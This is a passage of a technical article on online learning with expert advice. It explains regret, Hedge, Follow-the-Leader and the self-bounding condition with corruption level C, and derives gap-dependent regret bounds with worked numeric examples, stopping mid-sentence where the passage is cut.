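# Self-bounding environments and fast rates in prediction with expert advice

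## Prediction with expert advice and the worst-case regret bound

Prediction with expert advice is a problem in online learning, the part of machine learning that studies decisions made one after another, with feedback in between. In each of T rounds, a learner divides weight among N sources of forecasts or decisions, called experts, and then sees how well every expert did. The learner aims to do almost as well over all T rounds as the single best expert, without knowing at the start which one that is. Shibukawa and Ito (2026), in *Prediction with Expert Advice under Heavy-Tailed Losses*, give the example of an investor who spreads money over several trading strategies, which are the experts. *From Many Models, One* (2025) applies the same method to combining macroeconomic forecasts.

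Even when the losses are arbitrary, a good algorithm's total loss over T rounds with N experts exceeds that of the best expert by at most about √(T log N), where log is the natural logarithm. No algorithm can improve on that order for arbitrary losses, but many loss sequences are easier. When one expert is better than every other by a fixed margin, the excess can stay below a constant however large T is. Self-bounding environments, which Zimmert and Seldin introduced in work on a related problem, are a broad class of situations in which such a margin exists up to a limited amount of interference.

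### The protocol

Each round t = 1, …, T has the same three steps:

1. The learner chooses weights p_t, that is, non-negative numbers p_t(1), …, p_t(N) that add up to 1.
2. The environment reveals the loss vector ℓ_t, which holds the loss ℓ_t(i) of every expert i, a number between 0 and 1.
3. The learner suffers the weighted average ⟨p_t, ℓ_t⟩ = Σ_i p_t(i) ℓ_t(i).

The weights can be shares of an investment, or the probabilities with which the learner picks one expert to follow. In the second case, the weighted average is the learner's expected loss. The learner must choose p_t before seeing ℓ_t, but may use everything from earlier rounds. The experts' advice matters only through their losses.

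The learner sees the losses of all N experts, including those with no weight, so it never has to follow an expert to learn about it. In a bandit problem, the learner sees only the loss of the option it chose, so it has to use some rounds to try options out.

### Regret and pseudo-regret

Write L_T(i) for the total loss of expert i over T rounds. The regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best expert in hindsight:

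R_T = Σ_t ⟨p_t, ℓ_t⟩ − min_i L_T(i).

When the losses are random there is a second measure, the pseudo-regret, which compares the learner with the expert i* whose total loss is smallest in expectation:

R̄_T = E[Σ_t ⟨p_t, ℓ_t⟩] − min_i E[L_T(i)].

Regret and pseudo-regret can differ even with two experts and a fair coin tossed each round. On heads, expert 1 has loss 1 and expert 2 has loss 0; on tails, the losses are swapped. Whatever weights the learner uses, its expected loss is ½ per round, and so is each expert's, so every algorithm has a pseudo-regret of exactly zero. The expected regret, however, is positive. Suppose T = 2 and the learner always splits its weight evenly, so its total loss is 1. With probability ½ the two tosses agree, one expert has total loss 0, and the regret is 1. Otherwise both experts have total loss 1 and the regret is 0. The expected regret is therefore ½ after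 two rounds, and it grows to about √(T/(2π)) for large T, or 40 at T = 10,000.

The difference arises because regret compares the learner with whichever expert turned out luckier, which nobody could have known before the coins fell. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, extends the example to N independent fair coins. The pseudo-regret is still zero, but the expected regret is about √(T log N / 2), because the learner's single random sequence of losses is compared with the best of N. For this reason, Seldin considers pseudo-regret the more reasonable measure when losses are random. Pseudo-regret never exceeds the expected regret, since the average of a minimum is at most the minimum of the averages, and the two are equal when the losses are fixed in advance.

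### Hedge and its guarantee

The standard algorithm is Hedge, also known as exponential weights. It goes back to work by Vovk and by Littlestone and Warmuth in the early 1990s, and takes its name from a 1997 paper by Freund and Schapire. In round t it gives expert i the weight

p_t(i) = exp(−η_t L_{t−1}(i)) / Σ_j exp(−η_t L_{t−1}(j)).

The learning rate η_t > 0 sets how strongly the weights depend on differences in past loss. If one expert's total loss is 10 lower than another's, its weight is e ≈ 2.7 times as large when η_t = 0.1 and about 22,000 times as large when η_t = 1.

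For any sequence of learning rates that never increases, and any losses between 0 and 1, Hedge satisfies

R_T ≤ log N / η_T + (1/8) Σ_t η_t.

Mourtada and Gaïffas (2019), in *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime*, state the bound in this form and credit it to Chernov and Zhdanov (2010), in *Prediction with Expert Advice under Discounted Loss*. A short proof follows from lemmas that de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues (2013), in *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must*, collect. It replaces the learner's loss by a slightly smaller quantity that is easy to add up. For a constant rate η, the "mix loss" of round t is

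m_t = −(1/η) log Σ_i p_t(i) exp(−η ℓ_t(i)).

Since p_t(i) is proportional to exp(−η L_{t−1}(i)), the logarithms telescope, and the mix losses m_t over all T rounds add up to −(1/η) log[(1/N) Σ_i exp(−η L_T(i))]. Keeping only the largest term of the sum over i shows that this total is at most min_i L_T(i) + log N / η. By Hoeffding's lemma, the learner's loss in each round exceeds m_t by at most η/8. Together these bounds give R_T ≤ log N / η + ηT/8.

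The regret bound extends to decreasing learning rates because, for given losses, the total mix loss of constant-rate Hedge never increases with η. A learner with decreasing rates therefore accumulates no more mix loss than it would have with the last and smallest rate, η_T, from the start. The first term of the bound becomes log N / η_T, and the second becomes the sum of the η_t/8.

The two terms pull in opposite directions. A small rate makes the learner slow to leave the uniform weights, at a cost of log N / η_T, while a large rate makes it overreact to noise. The choice η_t = 2√(log N / t) balances them:

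- the first term is log N / (2√(log N / T)) = ½√(T log N);
- the second is ¼√(log N) · Σ_t 1/√t, which is at most ½√(T log N) because Σ_t 1/√t ≤ 2√T.

Their sum is √(T log N). This bound holds at every T simultaneously, so the learner does not need to know T in advance. Chernov and Zhdanov obtained the same bound as a special case of a result on discounted losses, where older losses gradually count for less. The standard textbook by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi had √(2T log N) plus a small constant. A learner that knows T can use the constant rate √(8 log N / T), which lowers the bound by a factor of √2, to √(T log N / 2).

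### Why no algorithm does better on arbitrary losses

Suppose each loss is 0 or 1, decided by an independent fair coin toss. Every algorithm then has expected total loss T/2. Each expert's total loss has mean T/2 and standard deviation √T/2, and the smallest of N such totals is typically about √(2 log N) standard deviations below the mean. Any algorithm's expected regret is therefore about √(T log N / 2), so at least one sequence of losses must cause at least that much regret.

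This figure matches the bound for Hedge with a known horizon, including the constant, but only in the limit of large N and T. *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Lower Bound on the Minimax Regret* (2015) proves a lower bound of the same order without taking a limit, by showing that the expected maximum of N random walks of T steps is at least 0.09√(T log N) − 2√T. The constants are loose, since that expression is positive only when log N exceeds about 490. For two experts, the minimax regret is known almost exactly. An algorithm that Thomas Cover published in 1967 keeps the regret below √(T/2π) + ½ on binary losses, as *Efficient and Optimal Fixed-Time Regret with Two Experts* (2022) recounts. The leading term is the expected regret of the one-coin example above, so for two experts a single fair coin is, to leading order, as hard as any adversary.

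If every expert's losses are fair coin flips, the experts are exactly tied and pseudo-regret is zero. Pseudo-regret is largest when the experts are nearly tied. Suppose one expert has mean loss ½ − Δ and all the others have mean loss ½. After t rounds the better expert leads by about Δt, but chance differences among N experts are of order √(t log N), so the lead becomes detectable only after about log N / Δ² rounds. Until then the learner cannot tell which expert to follow and incurs pseudo-regret of roughly Δ per round. The total over T rounds is about log N / Δ if T is long enough for the lead to become detectable, and about ΔT otherwise. These are equal when Δ = √(log N / T), where both are √(T log N). Pseudo-regret is lower for a smaller Δ because each mistake adds less, and for a larger Δ because the learner identifies the better expert sooner. Mourtada and Gaïffas recover the worst-case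 rate by putting this value of Δ into a lower bound for losses with a gap.

### A gap between experts, and Follow-the-Leader

The near-tie is a special case of a standard model. Suppose the loss vectors ℓ_1, ℓ_2, … are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every round draws from the same distribution regardless of what came before. Within a round the experts' losses may still depend on one another. Let μ_i be the mean loss of expert i, and i* the expert with the smallest mean. The gap is

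Δ = min over i ≠ i* of (μ_i − μ_{i*}),

the smallest amount per round by which any other expert is worse in expectation.

With a gap, Follow-the-Leader does very well, although it is cruder than Hedge. It puts all its weight on the expert with the smallest past loss, splitting it evenly if there is a tie, and is the limit of Hedge as the learning rate goes to infinity. It puts weight on a worse expert i only if the past loss of i is no larger than that of i*. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of this after t rounds is at most exp(−tΔ_i²/2), where Δ_i = μ_i − μ_{i*}. These bounds form a geometric series that sums to about 2/Δ_i². Each round spent on expert i adds Δ_i to the pseudo-regret on average, so expert i contributes at most about 2/Δ_i in total, which does not depend on T.

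Adding up these contributions gives a bound proportional to N, which is too loose. If all N − 1 worse experts trail by the same Δ, the expected regret in each round is at most Δ. Using this bound for the first 2 log N / Δ² rounds and the geometric series afterwards gives a total of about (2 log N + 2)/Δ, which grows only logarithmically with N.

Follow-the-Leader performs badly against an adversary. De Rooij and colleagues give two experts the losses ½, 0, 1, 0, 1, … and 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …. The second expert leads after round 1 and has loss 1 in round 2. The first expert then leads and has loss 1 in round 3. This pattern continues, so Follow-the-Leader has loss 1 in every round after the first, while each expert has loss 1 only every other round. In their simulation of 1,000 rounds, the regret of Follow-the-Leader was about 500, half the number of rounds. Hedge with a known horizon has a regret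 bound of about 19 for 1,000 rounds.

In a second experiment the losses also alternated, but a different start gave one expert a lead that it never lost, and this small change reversed the result. Follow-the-Leader had a total regret of ½, while the regret of Hedge with its worst-case learning rate kept growing. In general, the regret of Follow-the-Leader is at most the number of times one expert overtakes the leader. With i.i.d. losses and a gap, that number is finite with probability one, but it has no limit when the losses are arbitrary. *From Many Models, One* cites this lack of a worst-case guarantee when it compares the two methods for economic forecasting.

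### A running example

Mourtada and Gaïffas use a test case with ten experts whose losses are 0 or 1, drawn independently. One expert has mean loss 0.3, two have 0.4 and seven have 0.5, so N = 10 and Δ = 0.1. Over 10,000 rounds, the best expert has an expected loss of 3,000. A learner that always kept equal weights would have an expected loss of 4,600, and so a pseudo-regret of 1,600.

The worst-case bound √(T log N) is about 152 at T = 10,000 and about 480 at T = 100,000. In contrast, log N / Δ is about 23 at any T, which corresponds to log N / Δ² ≈ 230 rounds of uncertainty that each add 0.1 to the regret. After 230 rounds, the best expert leads each of the two runners-up by 23 on average, a little over twice the standard deviation of that lead, so the learner should seldom be unsure which expert is best from then on. The worst-case bound still grows by more than 300 between rounds 10,000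 and 100,000, which allows for mistakes the learner no longer has any reason to make.

*On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems* (Ito, 2021) gives the optimal regret rates for two settings: order log N / Δ, which does not grow with T, for i.i.d. losses with a gap Δ, and order √(T log N) for arbitrary losses. Researchers call an algorithm "best of both worlds" if it achieves both rates, or nearly so, without being told which kind of losses it faces.

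Running Follow-the-Leader and Hedge as two experts, with a second copy of Hedge choosing between them, does not preserve the constant regret that Follow-the-Leader would have had alone. De Rooij and colleagues explain that the second copy has its own regret guarantee of order √T, which is much larger than that constant. A useful solution must also handle losses that are not i.i.d., because a real expert's advantage is rarely the same in every round.

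## The self-bounding condition and what it requires of the losses

When losses are i.i.d. with a gap Δ, every unit of weight that a learner places on a worse expert adds at least Δ to its expected regret. The self-bounding condition keeps this property without assuming that the losses in every round come from the same distribution. It also allows rounds in which the best expert is not ahead by Δ, as long as the total shortfall stays below a fixed amount.

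### The condition

Write R̄_T(i*) for the learner's expected total loss minus that of expert i*, and S for the expected total weight that the learner places on all the other experts:

S = E[Σ_t (1 − p_t(i*))].

An environment satisfies the self-bounding condition with expert i*, gap Δ > 0 and corruption level C ≥ 0 if, for every algorithm,

R̄_T(i*) ≥ ΔS − C.

Suppose Δ = 0.1 and C = 20. An algorithm that puts half its weight on experts other than i* for 10,000 rounds has S = 5,000, so its pseudo-regret is at least 480. An algorithm that always follows i* has S = 0 and zero pseudo-regret, so the inequality holds trivially.

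The self-bounding condition is a lower bound on regret. It rearranges to S ≤ (R̄_T(i*) + C)/Δ, so an algorithm with small regret cannot have placed much weight on worse experts. For many algorithms, a small S in turn implies small regret, so the regret helps to bound itself, which explains the name. Zimmert and Seldin (2021) introduced the condition in *Tsallis-INF* to analyse one bandit algorithm on random and on arbitrary losses with the same argument.

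The term "self-bounding" has two other meanings in neighbouring fields, neither of which involves a gap between experts. In the theory of concentration inequalities, a self-bounding function is a non-negative function f of n independent variables that changes by at most 1 when one variable is left out, and for which these n changes add up to at most f. The variance of such a function never exceeds its mean. One example is the number of distinct values in a sample. In optimisation, the self-bounding property of smooth losses is the inequality ‖∇f(x)‖² ≤ 2L f(x), which holds for every non-negative function whose gradient is L-Lipschitz.

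### Reading the condition clause by clause

The condition must hold for every algorithm, including those that know exactly how the losses arise, so it is a property of the environment. Moulin, Esposito and van der Hoeven (2025), in *When Lower-Order Terms Dominate*, assume the inequality only for the learner whose regret they bound. That is enough for their proof, but the stronger form can be checked from the losses alone.

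The inequality must hold at the final round T but may fail at earlier rounds, as Masoudian and Seldin (2021) state explicitly in *Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits*. An expert that starts badly can therefore still serve as i* if T is large enough.

The learner does not know i*, Δ or C. They appear in the analysis of an algorithm and not in its instructions.

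The corruption level C can be any non-negative number, but the condition doesn't restrict the losses once C ≥ 2T. Since losses lie between 0 and 1, each unit of weight the learner places on other experts lowers its loss relative to i* by at most 1, so R̄_T(i*) ≥ −S. For any Δ up to 1, we also have ΔS ≤ S ≤ T, so R̄_T(i*) ≥ ΔS − 2T for any losses and any i*.

The condition stops being useful well before that point. Ito proved that Hedge with a decreasing learning rate, among other algorithms, has pseudo-regret of order

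log N/Δ + √(C log N/Δ)

under the condition. If C ≥ ΔT, the second term is at least √(T log N), which Hedge guarantees anyway. The quantity to compare with C is therefore ΔT.

Whether i* has to be the best expert depends on the same threshold. If the losses do not react to the learner, applying the condition to the algorithm that always follows some other expert i gives E[L_T(i)] − E[L_T(i*)] ≥ ΔT − C. So if C < ΔT, i* has a smaller expected total loss than every other expert. If C > ΔT, the condition can hold for an i* that is not the best. Shibukawa and Ito rule this out by separately requiring that i* be the unique expert with the smallest expected total loss.

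### One gap per option

Zimmert and Seldin gave each option its own gap. Their condition for a bandit problem is

R̄_T ≥ Σ_t Σ_i Δ_i P(I_t = i) − C,

where I_t is the option the learner chooses in round t and each Δ_i lies between 0 and 1. On the left they put the regret against whichever option has the smallest expected total, which is never smaller than the regret against a fixed i*.

If exactly one Δ_i is zero, the single-gap form follows for regret against the best option, with the same C and with Δ equal to the smallest of the other gaps. This step loses some information. In the running example, a learner with equal weights has a pseudo-regret of 1,600 over 10,000 rounds. The form with separate gaps gives exactly this value, while the single-gap form gives only 0.1 × 0.9 × 10,000 = 900.

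Separate gaps matter in bandit problems because the learner has to try each option, and the regret this adds depends on that option's gap. With expert advice, the learner sees every loss whichever expert it follows, and the regret bounds depend on the smallest gap and on log N. *Best-of-Both-Worlds for Heavy-Tailed Markov Decision Processes* (2026) covers a setting where the learner's actions also affect the situation it faces next, and its condition has one gap for each pair of situation and action.

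### The shortfall

The condition must hold for every possible algorithm, so it is hard to check directly. When the losses do not depend on the learner's choices, the condition has an equivalent form that involves only the losses.

Let δ_t(i) be the expected value of ℓ_t(i) − ℓ_t(i*), given the losses of all earlier rounds. This is the conditional gap of expert i in round t, and it can be negative. Call the amount by which the smallest of these gaps falls below Δ the shortfall of round t:

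h_t = max over i ≠ i* of max(Δ − δ_t(i), 0).

The self-bounding condition holds exactly when E[Σ_t h_t] ≤ C.

To see why, note that the learner fixes its weights before the losses appear. Its expected regret in round t, given the past, is therefore Σ_{i≠i*} p_t(i) δ_t(i). The weight off i* in that round is Σ_{i≠i*} p_t(i). Subtracting Δ times this weight and adding up the rounds gives

R̄_T(i*) − ΔS = −E[Σ_t Σ_{i≠i*} p_t(i) (Δ − δ_t(i))].

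The weights p_t(i) add up to at most 1, so the inner sum is at most h_t. Therefore R̄_T(i*) ≥ ΔS − E[Σ_t h_t] for every algorithm. The condition holds if the expected total shortfall, E[Σ_t h_t], is at most C.

Conversely, an algorithm with access to the conditional gaps can, in each round, put all its weight on the expert with the smallest gap if that gap is below Δ, and on i* otherwise. The inner sum then equals h_t in every round, so the inequality is an equality. If the expected total shortfall exceeds C, this algorithm violates the condition.

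Only the total shortfall matters, not when it occurs. Ito uses this to build a difficult environment in which the gap has a smaller value Δ′ for the first T′ rounds and equals Δ afterwards. This environment satisfies the condition as long as T′(Δ − Δ′) ≤ C. Shibukawa and Ito use the same device for unbounded losses, because a small gap at the start delays the learner in identifying the best expert.

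If the losses depend on the learner's weights, a total shortfall of at most C is sufficient but no longer necessary. Take two experts, and suppose the rival's loss equals the leader's when the learner gives the rival no weight, and exceeds it by Δ otherwise. A learner that always puts all its weight on the leader then faces a shortfall of Δ in every round. But every algorithm's regret to the leader is exactly Δ times the total weight it gives the rival, so the condition holds with C = 0.

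### The standard cases

With i.i.d. losses and a gap Δ, the conditional gaps are the differences in mean loss, which never fall below Δ, so C = 0. The form with separate gaps then holds with equality, because the pseudo-regret is the sum of each expert's gap times the expected weight on it.

The mean losses can change over time. Wei and Luo (2018), in *More Adaptive Algorithms for Adversarial Bandits*, assumed only that one option's conditional expected loss is lower than every other option's by at least Δ in every round. The shortfall is still zero even if the losses are dependent across rounds and their distribution changes. Zimmert and Seldin describe the case in which the means change but the gaps stay fixed.

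*Beating Stochastic and Adversarial Semi-bandits Optimally and Simultaneously* (2019) gives the example of choosing routes through a network. An attacker who periodically slows down every link by about the same amount changes all the delays but hardly changes the differences between them. With expert advice, a shift common to all experts has no effect on Hedge, because its weights depend only on differences in past loss. In a bandit problem, the learner sees one loss per round and can mistake a general change for a change in the option it tried. In the same paper's simulation of a bandit-type problem over 10 million rounds, the mean losses shifted between phases while the gaps stayed fixed, and two algorithms designed for i.i.d. losses had regret that grew almost in proportion to T.

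The condition also covers losses that an adversary has tampered with. Suppose the environment draws losses with a conditional gap of at least Δ, and an adversary then changes them. Let c_t be the largest change to any expert's loss in round t, and let B be an upper bound on the sum of the c_t. The adversary can lower the learner's loss and raise that of i* by up to c_t each, so the learner's regret in that round can fall by up to 2c_t. Zimmert and Seldin sum this over all rounds to obtain the condition with C = 2B. Their argument allows the adversary to react to the learner's earlier choices.

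Ito et al.'s *Nearly Optimal Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithms for Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (2022), which studies learners that see the losses of some of the options they did not choose, states the result with C = B rather than C = 2B. The factor of 2 only changes the constants in the regret bounds, but in general it is necessary. Suppose there are two experts with a gap of 0.1, and in each of 100 rounds the adversary lowers the worse expert's loss by 0.05 and raises the better expert's by 0.05. Then B = 5, but the experts are tied in those rounds, so the total shortfall is 10, which is 2B.

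In an example with two experts, the eventual best expert trails the other by 0.1 per round for 500 rounds and leads by 0.1 per round from then on. With Δ = 0.1, the shortfall is 0.2 in each of the first 500 rounds and zero afterwards, so C = 100. An algorithm that follows the other expert for 500 rounds and then switches meets the self-bounding condition with equality. It puts a total weight of S = 500 on the other expert, and its pseudo-regret is −50, which equals ΔS − C = 50 − 100.

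At T = 10,000, C is far below the threshold ΔT = 1,000. Ignoring constants, Ito's bound is about 7 + 26 = 33, compared with a worst-case bound of 83. At T = 600, the expert that will eventually win is still 40 behind, and its C of 100 exceeds ΔT = 60. The condition is then more useful with the other expert as i*, since that expert has trailed by 0.1 per round for only 100 rounds and needs C = 20. The two experts draw level at T = 1,000, where both need C = 100 = ΔT.

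### A growing lead is not enough

Suppose there are two experts, and the rival's loss minus the leader's alternates between +1 and −0.8. The leader's cumulative lead is never negative and grows by 0.1 per round on average, so the condition might seem to hold with Δ = 0.1 and a small C.

C has to be at least 0.45T, because the shortfall is zero in odd rounds, when the gap is 1, and 0.9 in even rounds, when the gap is −0.8. Even with a smaller Δ, C has to be at least 0.4T, because the condition must also hold for an algorithm that follows the rival in even rounds and the leader in odd rounds, and that algorithm's total loss is 0.4T below the leader's. Since 0.45T is more than four times ΔT, the resulting regret bound is worse than the one for arbitrary losses.

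Follow-the-Leader nevertheless has a total regret of ½ on these losses, all from the first round. Hedge with a decreasing learning rate also has bounded regret, because its weights depend on cumulative losses. The condition is therefore sufficient for small regret but not necessary.

Now suppose a fair coin decides in each round whether the difference is +1 or −0.8. The lead still grows by 0.1 per round on average, but the conditional gap is 0.1 in every round, so C = 0. The two environments differ in whether an algorithm could predict the rounds in which the rival does better, and such rounds count towards C only when they are predictable.

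Nobody can therefore calculate C from a record of losses without assuming something about how the losses arose. In the running example, the losses are random draws and C = 0. C is much larger if one such record of 10,000 rounds is treated as fixed in advance, so that an algorithm could know it. In about 30% of the rounds, the best expert has loss 1 and some other expert has loss 0, which gives a shortfall of 1.1. In almost all the other rounds, some expert ties with the best, which gives a shortfall of 0.1. The shortfalls add up to a C of about 4,000, or four times ΔT.

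Zimmert and Seldin encountered this difficulty with two kinds of bandit environment that Seldin and Slivkins had defined in 2014. In one, an adversary may alter a fixed fraction of the observations, small enough to leave at least half of the average gap. In the other, the best option's cumulative lead stays above a certain rate from some round onwards. Zimmert and Seldin could not prove that their algorithm's regret grows only logarithmically in these environments because, they wrote, the gaps are "cumulative rather than instantaneous".

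### Ties, near-copies and changes of leader

The single-gap condition does not give a fast rate when two experts are tied for best. If another expert always has the same conditional expected loss as i*, the shortfall is at least Δ in every round, so C ≥ ΔT for every Δ. In the fair-coin example, where one expert loses on heads and the other on tails, every algorithm has zero pseudo-regret, but the condition still gives a bound of order √T.

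The form with separate gaps allows ties, since several of the Δ_i can be zero, but most theorems built on it rule them out. Zimmert and Seldin assume a unique option with zero gap, as do *Nearly Optimal Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithms for Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* and *Data-dependent Bounds with T-Optimal Best-of-Both-Worlds Guarantees in Multi-Armed Bandits using Stability-Penalty Matching* (2025).

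The assumption that the best option is unique comes from the method of proof. The upper bound on regret contains a term for each option that depends on the probability of choosing it, and the condition supplies a negative term, proportional to Δ_i, that offsets that term. An option with Δ_i = 0 has no negative term. Zimmert and Seldin can remove one such option from the upper bound, but not two, because they rewrite its probability as 1 minus the sum of the others. In their experiments with i.i.d. losses, several tied best options did not worsen performance, and they conjectured that the assumption is unnecessary. Ito reports that a separate 2021 analysis obtained similar bounds for bandits with several best options.

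When an adversary alters losses that had a unique best option, the uniqueness assumption applies only to the losses before the alteration. Zimmert and Seldin point out that the altered losses may have several best options, or a different best option.

A near-copy of the best expert causes a similar problem. Suppose we add an eleventh expert with a mean loss of 0.301 to the running example, in which the best expert has 0.3. The smallest gap falls from 0.1 to 0.001, and log N/Δ rises from 23 to about 2,400, far above the worst-case bound of 155 at T = 10,000. Keeping Δ = 0.1 and counting the near-copy as a shortfall requires C = 990, close to ΔT = 1,000, and gives a bound of about 180. The near-copy is harmless in practice, since a learner that followed it for all 10,000 rounds would have an expected regret of only 10. The bounds are large because the condition treats weight on the near-copy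 as the same kind of mistake as weight on a bad expert.

The self-bounding condition is harder to satisfy when the best expert changes midway than when it merely starts slowly. Suppose that expert A leads expert B by Δ for the first T₁ rounds, and B leads A by Δ afterwards. With B as i*, the shortfall is 2Δ in each of the first T₁ rounds, so C = 2ΔT₁. The term √(C log N/Δ) becomes √(2T₁ log N), which depends on T₁ but not on T. If the change comes exactly halfway, C = ΔT and the advantage over the worst-case bound disappears. The two experts then have the same expected total loss. An algorithm that switched from A to B at the halfway point would have a pseudo-regret of −ΔT/2, because regret compares the learner with a single expert for the whole period.

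### Choosing Δ and C to suit the losses

The same losses usually satisfy the condition for many pairs (Δ, C). A larger Δ requires a larger C, because more rounds fall short of it, each by a larger amount. Ito's theorems hold for every i*, Δ and C that satisfy the condition, and the algorithm uses none of them. The smallest of the resulting bounds therefore applies.

Suppose that one of ten experts leads all the others by 0.05 in the first 1,000 rounds and by 0.2 afterwards. With Δ = 0.05, the lead never falls short of Δ, and the bound without its constants is log 10/0.05 ≈ 46. With Δ = 0.2, the lead falls short by 0.15 in each of the first 1,000 rounds, so C = 150 and the bound is about 12 + 42 = 54, which makes the smaller gap the better choice.

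If the weak stretch lasts only 200 rounds, the bound for Δ = 0.05 is still 46. For Δ = 0.2, C is now 30 and the bound is about 12 + 19 = 31, so the larger gap gives a smaller bound despite the corruption. The two bounds are equal when the weak stretch lasts about 690 rounds, although the constants in an actual theorem would change this number.

The pair Δ = 1 and C = 2T satisfies the condition for any losses between 0 and 1 and any choice of i*. With these values, Ito's bound becomes log N + √(2T log N), which has the same order as the worst-case guarantee.

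## How the condition yields a regret bound that does not grow with time

The self-bounding condition gives a regret bound when combined with an algorithm whose regret is small whenever it has placed little weight on experts other than the best one. The combination also bounds that weight. The condition alone does not show that any algorithm does well.

### The two premises

Write R for R̄_T(i*), the pseudo-regret against i*. The argument needs two inequalities:

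- The algorithm guarantees R ≤ √(A·S) + B on any losses, where A and B do not depend on T.
- The environment guarantees R ≥ ΔS − C.

A and B are usually multiples of log N. For example, Ito shows that a version of Hedge that sets its learning rate from the variance of past losses has A = 16 log N and B = 2 log N + ½. Since i* is unknown, the guarantee has to hold against every expert at once.

The algorithm's guarantee usually holds for each individual sequence of losses. Its regret to i* is at most √(A·X) + B, where X is the total weight that the learner placed off i* on that sequence. The environment's condition concerns the average S = E[X]. Because the square root is concave, Jensen's inequality gives E[√X] ≤ √S, so taking expectations of the guarantee gives R ≤ √(A·S) + B.

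### Solving for the regret

Substituting the rearranged condition, S ≤ (R + C)/Δ, into the algorithm's guarantee gives

R ≤ √(A(R + C)/Δ) + B.

R now appears on both sides, but on the right only under a square root. A large R would make the left side grow faster than the right, so the inequality can hold only up to some largest value of R. Moving B to the left, squaring and solving the resulting quadratic gives that value:

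R ≤ A/(2Δ) + B + √((A/(2Δ))² + A(B + C)/Δ).

Since √(x + y) ≤ √x + √y, a slightly weaker and more readable bound follows:

R ≤ A/Δ + B + √(A(B + C)/Δ).

T does not appear in the bound. When A and B are of order log N, the bound is of order (log N)/Δ + √(C(log N)/Δ).

Ito's general theorem has 2Δ instead of Δ in the last square root. This is apparently a misprint, because the algebra gives Δ, and so does Ito's corollary for the variance-based version of Hedge. Ito notes that in 2014 Gaillard and colleagues used a similar guarantee to derive regret of order log N/Δ for i.i.d. losses. Ito's theorem extends their result to the whole self-bounding class.

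### The running example

In the running example, N = 10 and Δ = 0.1, so A = 16 log 10 ≈ 36.8 and B ≈ 5.1. With C = 0, the exact solution of the quadratic is about 379, and the simplified bound is about 417.

Comparing the two premises as functions of S gives the same number. The algorithm's guarantee keeps the regret on or below a square-root curve that starts at 5.1, and the environment's condition keeps it on or above a line through zero with slope 0.1. The curve and the line meet at S ≈ 3,786, where both equal 379. Beyond that point the line is above the curve, so no algorithm with this guarantee can put more than 3,786 rounds' worth of weight on the other nine experts, even over a million rounds.

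If an adversary may change the losses by a total of 50, then C = 100. The line shifts down by 100 and meets the curve at a larger value, S ≈ 5,589, and the bound rises to about 459.

These figures are far above log N/Δ ≈ 23, mainly because of the constants in the algorithm's guarantee. The guarantee for this version of Hedge has a factor of 4 in front of the square root. Solving the quadratic squares that factor, so the leading term is 16 log N/Δ. An algorithm with a factor of 2 would have a leading term a quarter as large.

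Part of the excess arises because the derivation of A allows the losses of two experts to differ by 1 in every round. In the running example, the best expert's loss differs from any other expert's in at most half the rounds on average. Using this fact halves A and lowers the bound for C = 0 to about 194.

The worst-case bound √(T log N) stays below 379 until about T = 62,000, so the bound from the self-bounding condition is smaller only over longer horizons.

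### The same argument with a multiplier

Later papers usually replace the quadratic with an identity that looks trivial. For any λ > 0,

R = (1 + λ)R − λR.

Applying the algorithm's guarantee to the first term and the environment's condition to the second gives

R ≤ (1 + λ)(√(A·S) + B) − λ(ΔS − C).

The terms that contain S are (1 + λ)√(A·S) − λΔS. The square root is larger at first, but the linear term eventually overtakes it, and completing the square shows that the difference never exceeds (1 + λ)²A/(4λΔ). Whatever the value of S, therefore,

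R ≤ (1 + λ)²A/(4λΔ) + (1 + λ)B + λC.

This bound holds for every λ. The algorithm does not use λ, so the analyst can choose the best value for the given Δ and C. Setting λ = 1 gives A/Δ + 2B + C, which includes the full corruption level C. The best choice is λ = √(A/(A + 4Δ(B + C))), which gives the same bound as solving the quadratic. In the running example with C = 100, the best λ is about 0.68 and lowers the bound from 479 at λ = 1 to 459. With C = 1,000, the best λ is about 0.29 and lowers the bound from 1,379 to 825.

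Zimmert and Seldin introduce the method with λ = 1 and C = 0, where the identity is R = 2R − R, and then use λ to reduce the dependence on C. They thank Haipeng Luo for the idea behind their improved bound for large C.

The main advantage of the λ form is that it works for guarantees that are not functions of S alone. For Hedge with a decreasing learning rate, the upper bound divides the weight off i* in round t by roughly √t, so later mistakes count for less. The guarantee for Zimmert and Seldin's bandit algorithm sums a separate square root for every option in every round. Neither bound leads to a single quadratic in R. With λ, we can subtract λΔ times the weight off i* in each round from that round's term in the upper bound, then maximize the difference round by round.

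The λ form also removes the need for Jensen's inequality when the algorithm's guarantee holds for every sequence of losses. The bound on (1 + λ)√(A·X) − λΔX holds for each value of X, so the analyst can apply it before taking the expectation, as Ito does.

A third advantage is that the same formula gives the worst-case bound. Setting λ = 0 removes the self-bounding condition, and S ≤ T then gives R ≤ √(A·T) + B. Masoudian and Seldin use this in the bandit problem to derive both bounds by optimising λ and the weights jointly. As C grows, their bound for self-bounding environments changes continuously into the worst-case bound.

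The same transition occurs with expert advice. In the running example with T = 10,000, the algorithm's guarantee is always at most √(A·T) + B ≈ 612. The bound from the self-bounding condition reaches 612 when C is about 388, and for larger C the condition no longer helps. The rule of thumb that C should be below ΔT puts this point at 1,000 because it ignores constants.

### Why the square root falls only on the corruption term

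Suppose B is negligible. Without corruption, the substituted inequality becomes R ≤ √(A·R/Δ), and squaring it and dividing by R gives R ≤ A/Δ. When C is large, the quantity under the root is approximately A·C/Δ. Since C is fixed, it does not cancel with the R on the left, so the square root remains and the bound on R is about √(A·C/Δ).

The corruption term is therefore the geometric mean of C and the bound without corruption, A/Δ, which is about 368 in the running example. If C is smaller than A/Δ, corruption does not change the order of the bound. If C is much larger, multiplying it by 4 roughly doubles the bound.

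Zimmert and Seldin describe λ as a Lagrange multiplier for the self-bounding condition. Here, the best λ is the amount by which the bound rises when C increases by 1. In the running example it falls from 0.97 at C = 0 to 0.68 at C = 100, so 100 units of corruption raise the bound by only 80.

The exponent ½ on C comes from the exponent on S in the algorithm's guarantee. If the guarantee were proportional to S^γ for some γ between 0 and 1, the same substitution would produce a corruption term proportional to (C/Δ)^γ. Two other settings follow this rule:

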